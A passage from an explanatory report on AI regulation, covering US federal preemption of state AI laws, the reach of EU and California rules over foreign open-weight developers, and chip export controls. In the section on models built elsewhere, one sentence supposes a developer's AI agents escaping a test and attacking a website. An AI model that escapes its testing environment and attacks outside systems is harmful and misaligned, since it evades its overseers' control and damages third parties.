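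One clause in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in catastrophic risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets, though a state could argue that duties already in force aren't new. Even if that argument succeeded, California could hardly adopt the compulsory oversight that Newsom recommended in November.

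On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would keep more protective state laws in force. Obernolte hadn't endorsed the changes by the end of the month. Courts would need a way to decide which law is more protective, for example when a state demands faster incident reports but no audits. The National Governors Association proposes instead that the federal government be responsible for national and international risks and the states for how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

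Obernolte said on 22 November that Congress could still pass a bill in 2026. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers expected some movement but wasn't sure how much. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January.

### Models built and used elsewhere

Even a strict, well-enforced law reaches only companies that have something to lose in the place that passed it. The EU can fine a developer that sells there or shut it out of the market, and California can sue one that has offices or customers in the state. Suppose a company in another country trains a model, publishes its parameters and never sells anything in Europe. A criminal in a third country downloads the model and uses it to attack a hospital in Lyon. The AI Office could demand documents from the developer, but it would have no practical way to force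 a response and couldn't recall the copies.

A strict jurisdiction could even lose some of its influence. If a developer withdrew from the European market because approval was too slow, Europeans would lose access to its product but still be exposed to the risk, since the developer's agents could escape from a test in San Francisco and attack a German website. Few companies would leave such a large market to avoid an audit, but some might leave if approval took too long.

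A developer's home country has much more control. According to CSIS, on 12 June 2026 the American government blocked people who aren't US citizens from accessing two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. No European authority could have issued or reversed that order.

Governments can also try to control the specialised chips that developers need for training, since chips are physical objects that come from few suppliers. The United States restricts their export to China, but Chinese developers found they could rent the same chips in data centres in other countries. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued a rule to deal with this on 16 November 2026. Chip controls can slow a foreign developer, but they don't make it test its models or report its accidents. Its own government has to require that by law, or agree on common rules with other governments and let them check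 compliance.
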